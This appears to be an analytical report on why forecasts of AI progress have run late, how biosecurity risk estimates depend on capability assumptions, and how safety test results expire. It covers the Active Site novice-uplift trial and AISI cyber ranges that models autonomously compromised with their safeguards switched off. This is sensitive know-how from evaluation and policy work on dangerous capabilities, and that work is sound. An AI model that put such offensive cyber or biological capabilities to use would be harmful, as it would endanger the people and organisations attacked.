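On the revenue question, the outdated baseline accounts for roughly two-fifths of the median forecast's shortfall. That forecast, $16 billion, was 3.4 times the outdated starting figure. The same growth from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

Forecasts can be too high even when forecasters start from an outdated baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents based their forecasts on a score of 55% when o3 had already scored 71.7%, yet the median forecast was still too high.

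Even a fresh baseline for a forecast may be out of date within days. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a LEAP survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 had a result of 33%, equal to the median forecast for the end of 2030. OpenAI had released the model on December 11, nine days before the survey closed, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

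Five years of expected progress in a few weeks was measured on a test of only 15 problems. According to a note below the institute's article, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a real advance but added only two problems to those AI systems had already solved.

### A change of trend in 2024

Extrapolating a trend works badly when the trend has just changed. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, are 20 points apart. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024. The estimates for models from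 before 2023 are very uncertain, so the old rate is less certain than the new one.

The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. To check that the speed-up was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It came from WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

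In early 2025, forecasters couldn't know whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible given that uncertainty but would be too low if the faster trend held. On the Epoch index, the halfway rate is 11.5 points a year. After two years at the faster pace, a forecast using that rate would be 7 points too low, or about six months behind. A forecast based on the old trend would be about eleven months behind.

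The faster pace lasted. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5's score about thirteen months earlier, or close to 15 points a year. Many benchmark forecasts were half a year or a year late because forecasters missed the change of trend, but that doesn't come close to explaining why AI researchers expected the first Millennium Prize solution in the 2050s.

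### The habit of expecting little change

Experienced forecasters learn that most proposed events don't happen by the proposed date. This was true of AI for a long time. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) looked at 41 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that asked whether some development in AI would occur by a certain date. Only 11 did, so answering "no" every time would have been right on 73% of the questions.

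A related habit is to base forecasts on how often something has happened before. Many of the sceptics who answered LEAP's Millennium Prize question did this, noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027 and 20% by 2030, which is almost the same as a forecast that ignores AI. The match may be a coincidence, since many of the more optimistic panellists ignored the historical rate, and a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

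Some low answers reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI's abilities. The rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and many sceptics thought this nearly ruled out 2027 and 2030.

This habit can't explain every miss, however, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology.

### Intervals that were too narrow

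Forecasters who are unsure can say so by giving a wide range, but few do. In late 2024, the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. Before any answer was known, *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed that the respondents were overconfident. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. No possible answer falls within more than half of the ranges, although 90% of them should contain the correct one. Respondents who were unsure could have answered "0 to 100", which was certain to be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad.

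The AI Digest respondents did better. About 87% of their 80% intervals contained the right answer for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, so those intervals were slightly too wide. The figure was 76.5% for FrontierMath, 70% for the security benchmark Cybench, and only 57.7% for company revenue.

Narrow intervals don't explain why forecasts ran late, because they are as likely to hide an overestimate of progress as an underestimate. In Dillon's sample of 16 numerical questions about AI, 14 had outcomes outside the range that forecasters thought had a 50% chance of containing them, but half of all the outcomes showed faster progress than predicted and half slower. A narrow interval does turn a moderate error into a complete surprise, because the forecaster has left almost no probability for what happens. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave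 only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. OpenAI reached 98% about four months later, helped to some unknown degree by the June corrections. One such miss proves little, and the market had few traders, but an official who planned only for outcomes with more than a 5% chance would not have planned for this one.

### Set problems and new results

The largest misses were in mathematics, and they came mostly from a belief about what kind of task AI could do. Todd's estimate for a Millennium problem was low partly because Todd expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Many LEAP panellists also expected this gap. One mathematician on the panel contrasted Olympiad problems, which gifted teenagers solve in an afternoon with known techniques, with Millennium problems, which can take a whole career. Others thought that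 AI would need a new architecture, or that training a model to surpass experts might be a different problem from training it to match them.

The optimists replied that a lack of known answers is less of an obstacle in mathematics than in most fields, because a proof can be verified step by step even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. They also cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Many sceptics dismissed such statements as corporate talk. OpenAI produced a Navier–Stokes solution twenty months after the January 2025 statement.

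The sceptics were reasonable, because the gap was visible until quite late. In January 2026, Epoch AI launched a collection of problems that mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve. By May 1, AI had solved at most one of them, according to Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*. In a separate test of ten research-level problems, described by Scientific American, at least one AI answered six or seven essentially correctly, but the models also produced a lot of rubbish that people had to sort through.

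The gap between solving set problems and producing new results then closed within months. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. The sceptics correctly expected AI to master set problems first, but they overestimated the delay. They argued that producing new results is a different kind of task, which gave them no basis for predicting whether it would take AI one more year or thirty.

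### Is there a general bias towards slowness?

Some of the evidence that forecasts ran late would exist even if every forecast were perfect. Suppose a hundred milestones are each equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. A forecaster who knows this gives each one a median date five years away. After two years, about twenty milestones have arrived, all at least three years before their median dates. Anyone who scores only those twenty will conclude that the forecaster predicted dates that were far too late.

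Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows the effect in a simulation of 100,000 events with a perfect forecaster, whose probabilities look too low until every deadline has passed. The effect also appears in real data from Metaculus, where only 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines still in the future, yet including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. Lehmann proposes leaving out any question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is known. Forecasters can also give a probability for each year, so others can score the early years without waiting for the rest.

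Counting unresolved questions can reverse the conclusion that forecasts ran late. Dillon found that six of seven resolved questions about the date of an AI milestone had resolved early. But there were 41 such questions, and forecasters had given five of them at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis. Only two of those five had, so forecasters had, if anything, expected milestones too soon.

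Todd's review is exposed to the same problem. A forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 can be proven too low in September, as soon as a model passes it, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year is over. Scoring in October therefore catches more of the slow forecasts than the fast ones. The 2022 AI Impacts survey has this problem too, because any milestone reached so soon after a survey will usually have beaten its median date. But selection can't explain the eight milestones that the panel had given less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Even if the panel had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance, only about three should have arrived. Five of the eight arrived together with ChatGPT, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent surprises, but they are still evidence that the forecasts ran late.

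Asking forecasters to predict a benchmark score or revenue figure on a fixed date avoids the problem, as long as the forecasts aren't graded before that date. The AI Digest survey followed this approach. Its benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but its revenue forecast was far too low.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias in older forecasts either. Across 69 resolved questions, forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. In Dillon's earlier sample, the median forecasts implied that about 17 of the 41 yes-or-no developments would occur, but only 11 did. Most of these questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress, and their underestimates grew after progress sped up.

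Another objection is that benchmark scores may rise faster than general ability, because developers work hard to raise scores on well-known tests. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This is more a reason to question what a high score means than to excuse a wrong forecast, because forecasters can take developers' incentives into account. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that pattern would have been a better guide to FrontierMath than most experts' forecasts. Incentives also don't guarantee rapid gains. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first in its announcements, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% that the AI 2027 scenario had predicted.

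The most serious limit is that benchmark gains need not carry over to practical work. The measures that sped up in Epoch AI's analysis are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. RE-Bench covers machine learning research, but its tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected self-driving vehicles to spread slowly because companies must work through cities and regulations one at a time. A forecaster can be right about slow adoption even when their benchmark forecasts are far too low.

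Customers were paying for AI at almost twice the rate that even a group of AI enthusiasts had expected, which is the main evidence that the lateness is not a benchmark artefact. In mathematics, the first solution to a Millennium problem could by itself have been an event with a 10% chance that happened to occur, but the hundreds of other solved problems are much harder to attribute to chance. The underestimate since 2022 is real and large in mathematics and, to a lesser degree, in programming. For practical tasks whose results are hard to check, the forecasting record is too limited to show a bias in either direction.

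## How a risk estimate depends on what AI is assumed to do

A forecast that predicts AI capabilities too late does more damage when another estimate depends on it. Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI-assisted disaster has to judge how dangerous a capability would be and how likely AI is to have it. If they misjudge that likelihood, their estimate will be wrong even if they are right about the danger.

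### The formula

Write C for the event that AI has some capability by a stated date, and H for the harm. The total risk is then

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + P(not C) × P(H given not C)

P(H given C) is a conditional forecast, the probability of the harm given that AI has the capability.

Suppose an expert gives AI a 10% chance of reaching some capability by a certain date, and puts the annual risk of a disaster at 1.5% if it does and 0.1% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.24%. If AI then reaches the capability, the expert's figures imply a risk of 1.5%, about six times the published estimate, even though the expert hasn't changed their mind about how dangerous the capability is. Someone who sees only the 0.24% in a policy paper can't tell that it is out of date, because they don't know the three numbers used to calculate it.

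The less likely a capability seemed, the more its arrival raises the risk estimate. If the expert had given the capability a 60% chance, the total would have been 0.94%, and its arrival would have raised the estimate by only about 60%. The estimate can also turn out to be too high. If the date passes without the capability, it should fall from 0.24% to 0.1%.

### Expert estimates of epidemic risk

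The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The institute also asked for the risk under thirteen assumptions about AI capabilities. Under the assumption that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026, their median rose to 1.5%.

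The test has 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed it, gave parts of it to about three dozen leading experts. They averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Most participants in the forecasting study thought AI would not match a top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared AI with teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, before the study appeared. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports this finding next to the risk figures, so a careful reader can see that the condition has been met. Quoting only the 0.3% leaves this out. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026.

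If one forecaster's estimates matched the two medians, 0.3% for the total risk and 1.5% for the risk if AI passed the test, that forecaster must have put the chance of AI passing, P(C), at 20% or less. The second product in the formula can't be negative, so P(C) × 1.5% can be at most 0.3%.

Even a P(C) of 20% requires the risk to be zero if AI failed to match the team by early 2026. That isn't credible, because people could cause an epidemic without AI, and an AI that matched the team in 2027 could still add to the risk in 2028. If the person put the risk without that early match at 0.2%, then P(C) would be (0.3 − 0.2)/(1.5 − 0.2), or about 8%, which is a natural estimate for someone who expected AI to match the team after 2030. Once o3 had done so, the same person should have replaced 0.3% with 1.5%, unless the news also changed their mind about something else.

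This reasoning works for one person's estimates but not for a group's medians, because the median total risk and the median conditional risk may come from different people. An example with three invented experts, who each follow the formula exactly, shows how far apart the two medians can be.

| | Chance that AI reaches the capability | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
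| Expert 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| Expert 3 | 50% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

The median total and median conditional risk in this example are the same as in the real study, but the median expert gives the capability a 50% chance, far above the 20% limit. Putting the medians into the formula gives a total of 0.8%, while the median total is 0.3%. The published medians therefore can't prove that the experts thought early success unlikely. Their answers when the institute asked them for dates are better evidence that they did.

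For the same reason, updating the group's estimate requires asking each expert again and taking the new median, rather than simply adopting the 1.5% figure. Some experts may reasonably decline to adopt their old conditional estimate. An expert who imagined an AI that could match top virologists by early 2026 probably also imagined that it would be good at guiding a beginner through an experiment. If the test turns out to be easier for AI than the work it was meant to represent, passing it is a weaker sign of danger, and P(H given C) should fall.

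A later survey suggests that many forecasters did see it as a weaker sign, or hadn't noticed the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts that the institute collected some months after o3 matched the virologists. The median of 77 forecasters for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Meeting the condition had therefore not raised a typical informed estimate to the 1.5% given by the experts in the first study. The two studies had different respondents, though, so this doesn't show that those experts abandoned their estimate.

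### The effect of safeguards

The first study also examined safeguards, this time assuming that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert put the annual risk in that case at 1.25%. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that the AI safeguards included keeping frontier models proprietary. Together, the measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline, though that fraction is rough because it is also calculated from medians.

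The 0.4% estimate is encouraging, but it depends on assumptions about policy, which can fail just as assumptions about capability can. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its restrictions. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science headline listed by Homeland Security Newswire, but the scenario was based on mandatory screening in all the major economies.

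Safeguards may also prevent users from accessing some of a model's capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. But for most users, a weaker model answers requests about virology and other subjects with both harmful and beneficial uses. Anyone estimating the risk from such a system has to specify whether they assume these safeguards work.

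### Active Site's laboratory trial

The virology test measures how well a model answers questions, but the risk depends on what people can do with the answers. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory study of uplift for beginners in biology.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on low-risk tasks that require some of the skills needed to make a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

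Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
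| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the 27% forecast had been right, about 21 people with access to AI would have finished. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they no longer remember how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

The forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk fell less than this error might suggest. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense because laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker would need, and a result from 2025 is only partial evidence about 2028. The change was also small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. A quarter of them had initially put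 the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter had put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

### What the test and the trial each show

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means AI made success less likely.

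The main result doesn't reflect partial progress. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it, and 69% of those with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of those without it. These figures suggest that AI helped somewhat, but they don't overturn the main result, because completing most of the steps isn't enough to make a virus.

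The test and trial results are compatible because they measure different things. A virologist who writes a test question supplies the right details and vocabulary, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a bad answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong." Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can be easier to diagnose than a beginner's description. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

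A test score can therefore overstate how much AI helps a beginner. But the trial may understate how much AI could help outside it, as one of its researchers argues in a post for METR (2026). Participants had four hours of training in using AI, while real users may have months to learn, and other companies may build tools that make a model easier to use. The trial also studied only beginners, so it didn't measure how much AI would help a team of trained scientists, which would be harder to test.

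*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people overrate how much protection inexperience gives, because beginners can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI managed the cell culture task, far more than the researchers had expected. However, hardly anyone in either group completed all the core tasks in eight weeks.

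### How old the trial's models are

Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. When Active Site published the results in February 2026, the evidence was already six months old, and by December 2026 it was more than fifteen months old. Many people still cite even older results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, includes two studies that found no significant uplift in planning an attack. OpenAI ran one on GPT-4. RAND, a think tank, ran the other on models from the summer of 2023, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

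There is some evidence that newer models would have changed the outcome. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the Active Site participants' notebooks and AI conversations, concentrating on a core task that began with design choices participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as past this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had taken a workable design into the laboratory. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Wrong advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that observers had blamed on clumsy laboratory work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly written questions.

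The 41% is probably too high for the other participants, because people who got the design right may also have been better in the laboratory. On the generous assumption that all 60 people in the AI group who started the task had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed it, twice the actual number. More people might then have finished all three core tasks, but no more than about 14, because only 18% of the AI group completed the last one, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Better advice on that last task might have raised this limit, but only a new trial could show by how much.

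### What later studies have found

Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still discussed such a study as future work. Most newer studies have examined written plans or tasks done on a computer.

The largest effect comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which 57 beginners worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the AI-assisted beginners scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models score on their own. Some of that difference may arise because the beginners used older models, but it also fits the laboratory finding that beginners don't get the most out of AI.

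Studies of written plans have found less benefit from AI. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or used to work at Amazon, tested a model before its release by asking non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with the model and others with only public tools. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. Some AI-assisted plans did contain instructions as good as an expert's, which shows that a model can sometimes provide such instructions without reliably improving its users' plans.

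*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report from November, describes a planning trial that is too small to show much. Ten beginners used a model called Beam and ten used another, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The developer wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available, so the trial had no group without AI. The results therefore can't show whether either model was better than an internet search.

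Another planning study compared three of Anthropic's models. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical errors. Those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and none of them produced a complete protocol. But users of the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so some of the differences between models may be chance.

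The developers' own risk ratings sound more alarming. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) concludes that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace rare experts. OpenAI treats the August 2026 versions of its GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. These ratings are partly precautionary. The Hindustan Times reports that the leading companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Being unable to rule out such help is different from having measured it, and companies have good reason to add safeguards before anyone has measured it precisely.

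Together, these results make it unsafe to assume that current models provide as little uplift as models did in mid-2025, but the results don't show that the uplift in a laboratory is large. After seeing the Active Site result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of people with AI would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts predate Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of the models' mistakes and may already be too low.

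Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result would change the risk. If 25% of people with AI finished, against 5% without it, the median estimate for 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants finished, it rose to 1.3%. A government that already had these answers could start revising its estimate the day a new trial came out.

### Stating the assumption beside the number

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, had already estimated the annual chance that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The estimate is 0.15% at baseline. It rises to 1.0% if a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory.

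Both numbers are very uncertain, and Righetti gives 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% for the first and 0.15% to 13% for the second. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. But later readers can check whether AI has passed the thresholds and choose the appropriate figure. The Active Site trial used simpler tasks than Righetti's threshold requires, and its main result showed no sign of a ten-point gain. Someone who relied on the baseline in 2025 therefore had a reason to, and knows which new result would require a different figure.

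A risk estimate can assume that AI reaches a certain benchmark score or produces a certain result in a trial. Researchers can run a benchmark on a new model within days, but a high score may be poor evidence of what people can do in a laboratory. A trial measures something much closer to the harm, but Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so newer models had already overtaken the ones it tested by the time it produced a result. Researchers can use both, treating a new benchmark score as a reason to review the estimate and a trial result as a reason to change it.

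Forecasters can't list every assumption behind a risk estimate, because the risk of an epidemic depends on many things that AI might or might not be able to do. They only need to list the few that would change the estimate most, each with its probability, its date and the risk if it turns out to be true. A forecaster whose answers matched both of the study's medians might write, "0.3% a year in 2028, assuming an 8% chance that AI matches a top team on the virology test by early 2026, and 1.5% if it does." In April 2025, a reader could have seen from this that the 0.3% was out of date.

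## How safety tests expire

Many assumptions about AI capabilities come from safety tests, in which an evaluator gives a model difficult or dangerous tasks and counts how many it completes. The result applies to one model on one date, with the tools and computation the evaluator allowed. People who rely on it usually want to know something broader, such as what attackers could do next year with whatever models they can get.

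Claims that a model is safe often rest on tests it failed. A failure shows only that the model didn't manage the task under those conditions, whereas a success without cheating shows that it can do the task, whatever is discovered later. Recent tests of AI cyberattacks show how quickly failures can stop being informative.

### Cyberattack tests, 2025 to 2026

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* reported that AI had exploited some software flaws on its own and, with human help, found a new flaw in widely used software, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, had more evidence from real attacks. Security analyses by AI companies indicated that malicious actors and state-associated groups were using AI tools to assist their operations. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Philip Fox,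 one of the edition's core writers, describes state-level actors using AI for semi-autonomous attacks.

Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had evidence that a model could carry out attacks without human help, though only in simulation. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended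 network.

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and sceptics suspected hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found strong support for the claim about exploiting flaws. On an index of about fifteen security benchmarks, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

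The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

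AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

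On December 1, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both compromised Zero Energy in every completed run (full results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capabilities during the year, but CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress was still faster than predicted.

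| Cyber range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
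| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A perfect score on Zero Energy doesn't mean that these models could break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to watch for intruders or respond to them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked the latest security updates.

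A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models could take over such a network from the inside, but not that they could have broken in from outside. The error probably doesn't explain the improvement between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never succeeded.

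The lack of internet access and human guidance also held the models back, and AISI thinks larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he considered it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

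### How a result stops applying

Most obviously, a test result stops describing the frontier when a stronger model arrives. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. By September, anyone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy would have underestimated what AI could do. The results would still be accurate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its failures still matter to someone deciding whether it should stay on the market.

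Two versions of a model can also share a name. After its April tests, AISI received a version of Mythos Preview saved later in development. This version succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones and was the first to complete the Cooling Tower range. Epoch AI found that some people who rated GPT-5.5 as highly as Mythos Preview were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and they were right about that version. A test result is therefore safe to reuse only for the exact version that the evaluator tested.

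The same version of a model can do more with better tools or more inference compute. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of narrower security tasks on which each model may use only 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under this cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A 2.5 million token cap would have ended such a run about 3% of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

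The cap is useful for comparing models over time, but it understates what each can do. A failure on a small budget is still evidence that an attack isn't cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average price on Zero Energy, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6, while the median run cost $168. The supporting software matters too, though usually less. When METR (2026) moved its tests to a new software system, two of the five models it compared did significantly worse on the same tasks, and the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes.

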